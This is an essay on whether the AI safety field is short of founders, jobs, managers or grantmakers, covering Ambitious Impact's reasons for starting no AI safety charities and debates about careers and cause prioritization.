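Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers under experienced mentors, thinks his field is also short of founders. *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) reported that applications from would-be mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and those from would-be fellows 1.8-fold, while the number of researchers deployed was growing only 1.25-fold. Kidd would like the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would require growth of about 1.33-fold to 1.78-fold a year. At 1.25-fold a year, it would grow only about sixfold. He concluded that training programs and founders were the main constraints.

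Kidd blames the field's culture. He says researchers get more status and often more pay, and the skeptical, cautious people who worry most about AI are rarely the type to start companies. He declares a conflict of interest, as the founder of an AI safety organization, and calls the post a set of hot takes with less support than he would have liked.

His growth rates show that something is slowing people down between applying and working. It could be a lack of founders, but a lack of money, supervisors or jobs would produce the same pattern. Applications can also grow faster than the number of good applicants because a program becomes famous. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025. Kidd said the fellows' technical ability had risen throughout. One critic thought their overall quality had fallen, because many could no longer explain why AI might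 threaten humanity's existence.

Several readers doubted that more encouragement would produce the right founders. Neel Nanda, a researcher who mentors at MATS, recommends founding only after some experience in the field, because founders constantly have to make difficult judgments with nobody senior to defer to and often no clear sign when they are wrong. He struggled to think of a successful AI safety organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Kidd replied that people learn founding best by doing it, and that organizations for training or advocacy don't need founders with research skills. Others answered that people who train or advocate also need to understand the subject. Savoie's argument that newcomers can succeed is harder to apply to AI safety, where organizations have no measure of success as simple as a vaccination charity's count of vaccinated children.

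In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) had started from a different shortage, that of jobs in AI safety. He had recently founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and admitted that this biased him. While hiring for it, he saw far more good candidates than he could employ. He guessed, without a solid method, that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as jobs. The lower figure counts people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one those who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. He proposed more founders as the remedy, since each new organization would employ some of the people whom others had rejected.

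He also thought that failure would do little harm, because many of these people would otherwise do no AI safety work and could join another organization if theirs closed. But funding was another obstacle. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on grants for technical AI safety research, replied to Hobbhahn's post that new organizations often brought complications, particularly with young founders, and that she would set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's training.

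Another reader argued that most people able to found an organization could also be middle or senior managers in an existing one, where they would probably do more good. Hobbhahn answered that it depends on how much managing they would get to do there, whether their research plan fits an existing organization, and how fast the field needs to grow. He thought that at the pace of hiring in 2023, they could build a team faster by starting their own organization. The reader pointed out that large companies are usually about as likely as small ones to grow by a given percentage. An organization of 200 that grows by 20% adds 40 jobs, while a new one that doubles from five people to ten adds five.

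The disagreement depends on whether AI safety organizations can grow like that. A commenter who had asked several of them why they didn't hire more people came to think that growth was harder than it looks. Large groups are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's mistakes damage the reputation of the rest. Hobbhahn argued for founding only in exceptional cases, and he agreed with much of the objection. He wrote that it is normally much smarter to join an organization and help it grow from within, and that founding is not the best move for most people.

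By 2026 there was much more evidence about hiring, but little about founders. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviewed the posts and documents she could find from about the previous three years and found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. Zurek guessed that it could use more, but it might equally have enough founders and too little support for them. There was better evidence that organizations were struggling to find senior researchers and heads of operations. Research fellowships expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, many of them juniors who need supervision. Zurek warned that much of her information came from Kidd, MATS and one large funder, so her review isn't an independent check on Kidd's view.

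The best reason to think Kidd is at least partly right comes from that funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected it to direct about $1 billion to AI that year. He knew of dozens of projects that someone ought to start, and his colleagues were headhunting people to start them. Projects with funding available but no founder are what we would expect to see if founders were scarce. But Muehlhauser called the supply of founders "another bottleneck" only in a footnote. He thought grantmakers could find more founders if they had more time to look, and he was writing to recruit grantmakers. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, put the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at 30 to 60.

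Many commenters on Muehlhauser's post had noticed the shortage of jobs. The writer Scott Alexander complained that organizations announce a desperate need for people, then turn down all of the thousands of very smart ones who apply. He no longer urged his friends to answer such calls. Both sides can be right, because organizations are mostly rejecting junior people while looking for senior ones they can't find. A junior applicant with ten rejections has little reason to think the field is short of founders like them. An experienced researcher might create jobs for several junior people by founding an organization, but would often have to leave a team that needs someone to supervise its existing junior staff.

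## Why Ambitious Impact starts no AI safety charities, and the dispute over careers in AI

Kidd and Hobbhahn want more people to found AI safety organizations. AIM has helped launch more than 50 charities but has never run a round for AI safety. Savoie has only briefly explained why, mostly in answer to Forum users who wanted him to change his mind.

### What Savoie said in 2023

In October 2023, Yanni asked in *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?* how to get more AI safety organizations started. Yanni had the impression that the field had many talented people but only one job for every hundred of them. The people it rejected probably wouldn't move to other good causes, and some might end up making AI more powerful instead.

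Savoie answered the same day that AIM wasn't short of money. Funders had offered many times to pay for AI work, and AIM didn't expect to accept, however much funding was available. He said plenty of others had tried, including the think tank Rethink Priorities and the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project. He thought it more interesting to ask why they had produced so little when the field had so much funding and unused talent.

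Another user, Elliot Davies, suspected the real reason was simply that Savoie doubted AI safety was important. Savoie replied that 0% of his staff, himself included, ranked AI as their top cause. Their reasons varied but clustered around "something close to epistemic scepticism". Davies pointed out that a cause can be important without being anyone's top cause, and asked Savoie whether people in the movement should work on AI safety. Savoie didn't answer in the thread.

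His replies are compatible with three claims: AI doesn't matter much; it matters a great deal, but nobody can tell which safety projects help; or some projects clearly help, but AIM is the wrong organization to start them. The 0% figure from the poll of AIM's staff is weak evidence for the first claim. People who most want to work on AI are unlikely to apply to an organization that launches health and animal charities, so the poll mostly reflects who chose to work there.

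### Doubts about evidence

AIM had been a little more specific in 2020, when a reader asked why it had no longtermist charities. It replied that it didn't think they had the highest impact, "for epistemic not ethical reasons". An epistemic reason would be that we know too little about how to help future people, rather than that they count for less. AIM also mentioned that other people were considering an incubator for AI or longtermist projects, and raised no objection.

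Savoie explained more of his reasoning in his 2025 question session, when a reader asked about expected value, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability. He said that he is comfortable with risk but discounts expected-value models when they are uncertain, because estimated effects tend to shrink toward zero as evidence comes in. His own career provides an example, since the trials that persuaded him to send vaccination reminders found far larger gains than GiveWell later estimated. If estimates based on randomized trials can shrink that much, estimates for AI safety might be even further off, because no trial can show that a research agenda made a catastrophe less likely.

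An invented example shows the limits of this argument. Suppose one model puts a malaria charity at 10 times the value of giving cash, and another puts an AI safety project at 200 times. A skeptic who expects the malaria estimate to keep 80% of its value and the AI estimate to keep 2% would score malaria at 8 and AI at 4, and choose malaria. But if the AI estimate were 2,000 times, the same skeptic would score the project at 40 and should choose AI. Models that count future generations can easily produce numbers that large.

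The skeptic can keep choosing malaria only by discounting bigger claims more heavily. One reason to do so is the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option that looks best to be one whose value has been overestimated. Savoie mentioned it in a comment defending an animal charity evaluator's methods. But the conclusion then depends on the size of the discount, and Savoie hasn't published a figure.

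AIM's position also has a consistency problem. An older Forum post, *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes*, makes much the same argument about calculations that rest on guesswork, but it lists animal suffering among the speculative causes, alongside existential risk. AIM has launched many animal charities. The best defense is probably that the uncertainty is different. Nobody knows how much a shrimp's suffering matters, but a charity can count the shrimp whose treatment has changed. With AI safety, both the size of the danger and the effect of the project are in doubt.

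That defense works better for research than for training. A program that places people in government can count its placements, even if the final effect on AI risk stays unknown. AIM has already launched something like this without planning to. Its charity Training for Good began with no AI focus and later ran two AI-related fellowships.

### Yanni's complaint about the for-profit program

Yanni returned to the subject after AIM opened Founding to Give, its program for people who would start companies and donate the proceeds. In *Ambitious Impact launches a for-profit accelerator*, Yanni objected that AIM had entered the extremely competitive for-profit startup market before trying to help AI safety. Yanni argued that very smart people couldn't get AI safety jobs because there were too few organizations to hire them, while companies were spending tens of billions of dollars to make AI more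 capable. Yanni also suspected that some people knew why longtermist startups were so hard to launch but kept quiet, partly to avoid shaming those who had failed.

Several readers thought AIM simply didn't rate AI safety as highly as Yanni did. They added that its donors and staff knew this, and that no organization has a duty to work on someone else's favorite cause. One person objected to the word "favorite" because, if some causes really are better than others, it makes sense to argue about AIM's choice. I think that objection is correct, but it doesn't give AIM's staff any reason to change their minds.

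Other replies questioned whether a shortage of organizations was the problem. One commenter thought new AI safety groups found money more easily than new global health or animal groups, and gave the example of Redwood Research, which received over $20 million in roughly its first two years. Another had heard that technical research was short of people who could manage researchers, in which case a new organization would compete with existing ones for the same few managers. A third suggested that few interventions may do more good than harm. Yanni answered that such caution leads to inaction while AI companies pull further ahead.

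The point about managers is the strongest objection to Yanni's proposal. If it is right, new organizations wouldn't employ many of the good people who are going without jobs. The comparison with Founding to Give is also out of date, since Baas and T.K. announced that AIM has dropped that program to concentrate on nonprofits. That makes it more believable that AIM would also be the wrong organization for AI safety.

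### Why incubating AI safety projects has been hard

Yanni's suspicion that nobody would discuss the difficulties was only partly fair, because two teams had published accounts of theirs. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project ran from April 2020 to May 2021 and spent about $300,000. More than 250 people answered its surveys, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both longtermism and entrepreneurship. Ten people joined a part-time fellowship, which led to three offers of funding, but only one participant accepted and started work. The team also tried to match founders to 15 promising ideas, but only one idea reached the stage where its adviser evaluated candidates.

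Kagan, Leung and Clifford (2021) wrote in *What we learned from a year incubating longtermist entrepreneurship* that they closed their project mainly because of staffing, though one founder also doubted the program's value. They still thought someone should probably be doing this work, and would have been particularly excited by an incubator for a single area, such as AI safety, run by people with a background in it. The project's closure therefore doesn't support the view that AI safety is unimportant or that incubating AI safety organizations can't work.

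A reader, An1lam, thought the program had resembled ordinary EA activities and hadn't been entrepreneurial enough. Leung replied that copying the usual startup method wouldn't quite work. A software founder can release a product, see whether customers want it and improve it, but many longtermist projects get useful feedback slowly, and some could do serious damage. Leung wanted founders to show that they had thought carefully about the harm a project might do, not to avoid every risky project.

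Rethink Priorities tried next. In *Incubating AI x-risk projects*, Ben Snodin wrote that his team began in 2023 with about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, looked for founders for four, and expected to launch one, a program to prepare students for careers in US policy. The team also ran an advocacy project itself. The work took about two and a half person-years over eight months. Snodin estimated that five full-time people would launch about two projects a year.

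He found that founders in this area needed to know the field and care about avoiding harm, which ruled out many experienced entrepreneurs. Some ideas didn't need a new organization, only an existing team willing to take them on. Money was also much harder to get than he had expected, and funders were especially skeptical of incubators. That is hard to reconcile with Savoie's account, from the same autumn, that funders had offered AIM money many times. Perhaps they trusted AIM's track record and not the idea of incubation. If so, AIM was turning down support that the people who wanted to do the work couldn't get.

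Savoie had also pointed Yanni to AIM's advice for people who want to start incubators, which is mostly discouraging. Charity Entrepreneurship guessed that fewer than 5% of people are suited to founding a nonprofit, and reported that the top fifth of its founders typically produce most of the impact. Its charities' success depends on many decisions whose effects multiply, so a charity that gets nine out of ten right may still achieve little. It therefore prefers a few excellent charities to a large batch, and thinks 19 out of 20 would-be incubator founders should start a direct project instead.

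None of this advice is specific to AI, but it helps explain why weak feedback would trouble AIM so much. AIM says its selection system has a correlation of about 0.7 with how well charities are doing two years later, where 1 would be perfect prediction. It could calculate that only because it could judge how well the charities were doing. An AI safety incubator could check after two years whether its organizations had money, staff and publications, but it would struggle to tell which had reduced the danger, and therefore which kind of founder to look for.

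Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told Austin Chen in 2026 that he has advised perhaps two dozen people against starting incubators, usually because they had never produced valuable work in the field themselves. By that test, AIM should stay out of AI safety. Savoie was less strict in the talk AIM published as *Building backwards*, where he said that the people running a program don't always need much experience of the career if they can bring in advisers who have it. AIM could presumably hire such advisers, so its lack of expertise explains why it starts no AI safety charities now better than it would explain a permanent refusal.

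Other organizations have since begun helping people start AI safety organizations and projects. Seldon Lab runs a 12-week program in San Francisco for young companies working on AI safety. Halcyon Futures helps leaders from business, policy and academia start ambitious projects, and BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, has an incubator. Catalyze Impact, whose co-founder advertised it in Yanni's 2023 thread, set out to incubate research organizations.

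Chen's own incubator, Surplus, opened in 2026 for software projects, including tools that use AI to help people reason and work together. It offers $100,000 in seed funding and three months in San Francisco. People who want to found an AI safety organization can now apply to programs like these, so AIM's absence matters less than when Yanni first asked.

### The movement's turn to AI

The argument about AIM is part of a wider one about how much effective altruism should focus on AI. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known source of career advice, announced that it would direct its new work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Its articles on other causes would stay online. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, wrote that companies might plausibly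 develop AGI by 2030. The version on the organization's own site, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025), has "within the next decade" instead.

Some readers worried about what the movement would lose. Håkon Harnes asked whether a separate brand for AI careers could have preserved 80,000 Hours' reputation as a more neutral adviser, and what would happen to people who first come to effective altruism through global health or animals. *80000 Hours pivots to AI*, written by a newcomer, said the change might be justified but objected to how little say the community had. A user called untanglerfish wanted a public commitment to change back if investment in AI collapsed or models failed to reach some benchmark by 2030.

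In another discussion, Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours agreed that there were some worrying signs of people losing sight of what does the most good, and wanted more research comparing causes. But Koehler thought it was hard to stay open to changing one's mind while pursuing a goal with enough focus to succeed.

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, proposed a broader agenda in his October 2025 essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He argued that the movement should help the transition to a world with advanced AI go well, rather than fade away or retreat to its older causes. He included neglected problems beyond technical safety, such as the welfare of AI systems and the use of AI to seize power. If he is right, founders may be most useful on those problems, where there are fewer organizations to join.

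So far, the people who expected rapid AI progress have been more accurate. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, assessed 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd had expected faster progress than most, but still predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

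It is now very hard to argue that AI is unimportant, and the 2023 figure for AIM's staff predates most of this progress. Savoie's rule of thumb about uncertainty also looks less reliable, because AI outcomes were more dramatic than the forecasts. But he applies the rule to whether interventions work, and better models neither show which safety projects reduce the risk nor make AIM better qualified to choose among them.

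Fast AI progress may even weaken the case for founding. If, as Savoie estimated, a charity needs three to eight years before it can run without its founders, one launched in 2027 would reach that point between 2030 and 2035, perhaps after the AI systems it was meant to address had arrived. It could do useful work before then, but someone who expects AGI by 2030 has a good reason to join an existing team or start a project inside one. Snodin's team moved in that direction when it stopped looking for outside founders by default.

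### Several causes, or one?

Savoie (2024) set out his general view in *Cause Plurality vs Cause Prioritization*, published in November, a few months before 80,000 Hours announced its change. He argued that most charities compare causes too little and that effective altruists often compare them too much. He would keep a list of about five top causes, since large differences between causes are easier to judge than small ones. For example, he is confident that donkey sanctuaries aren't among the best uses of money, but not that malaria nets beat shrimp welfare, or the reverse.

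He also had a practical reason. He suspected that more than three to five new charities a year in one area would compete for the same founders, mentors and money. The first or second charity in a new area could therefore do more good than the tenth in a slightly better one.

The essay doesn't discuss AI directly, and it can support either side. It clearly counts against a movement putting nearly everything into AI, but it also gives AIM a reason to add AI safety to its own list, since deep uncertainty is supposed to be the reason for keeping several causes. AIM could answer that AI safety isn't one of the mountains, or that other people are already climbing it, but Savoie gives neither answer in the essay.

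In one reply, a user called tlevin argued that the movement may benefit from supporting many causes, but a person usually gains a lot by specializing, because two half-time jobs in different causes are unlikely to beat one full-time job. On that view, an adviser can tell one person to commit fully to AI safety and still think it would be a mistake for everyone to do so.

### Where a thousand people should go

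Savoie's argument about careers depends on absorbency, or how many people a path realistically has room for. According to Ambitious Impact's transcript of the London talk, he multiplies the impact per person by that number. He said that there are about 125 presidents in the world, but that this doesn't make becoming one a path he can recommend.

Suppose top AI safety organizations have 30 openings, each worth 10 units of impact, and government has 500, each worth 2. Filling them all would produce 300 units at the AI safety organizations and 1,000 in government. One very good applicant should still try for an AI safety organization. But a group advising 1,000 people would do much more good by sending most of them to government, provided they could get hired and wouldn't just replace people who would have done the same work.

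When the host asked how 80,000 Hours should change its advice, Savoie said it should consider absorbency, meaning how many people a career path can take. He imagined an AI movement with 1,000 people about to graduate, and said that deciding where to put them all is a fundamentally different problem from maximizing one person's impact. He said that if a large adviser recommends something with "three slots", many people will apply and be angry.

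Savoie is talking about careers in general when he complains that too many people are steered toward too few openings. He didn't say that too many people work on AI. He called it "super exciting" that Horizon, a fellowship program, places people in AI policy jobs, and he also praised the Tarbell fellowship for journalists. Yanni and Scott Alexander complain specifically that AI safety organizations turn away talented people, and Yanni wants more such organizations, not fewer people interested in AI.

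Absorbency only partly supports the narrower complaint, because extra applicants let an employer choose someone better and the number of jobs isn't fixed. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, written as a great deal of new money was arriving, predicts that the movement's main shortage will be talent and calls for many more incubators like AIM. Few of the rejected applicants would become founders, since Savoie describes founding as a path for few people. New organizations would help the rest only if they could find enough experienced staff to supervise them.
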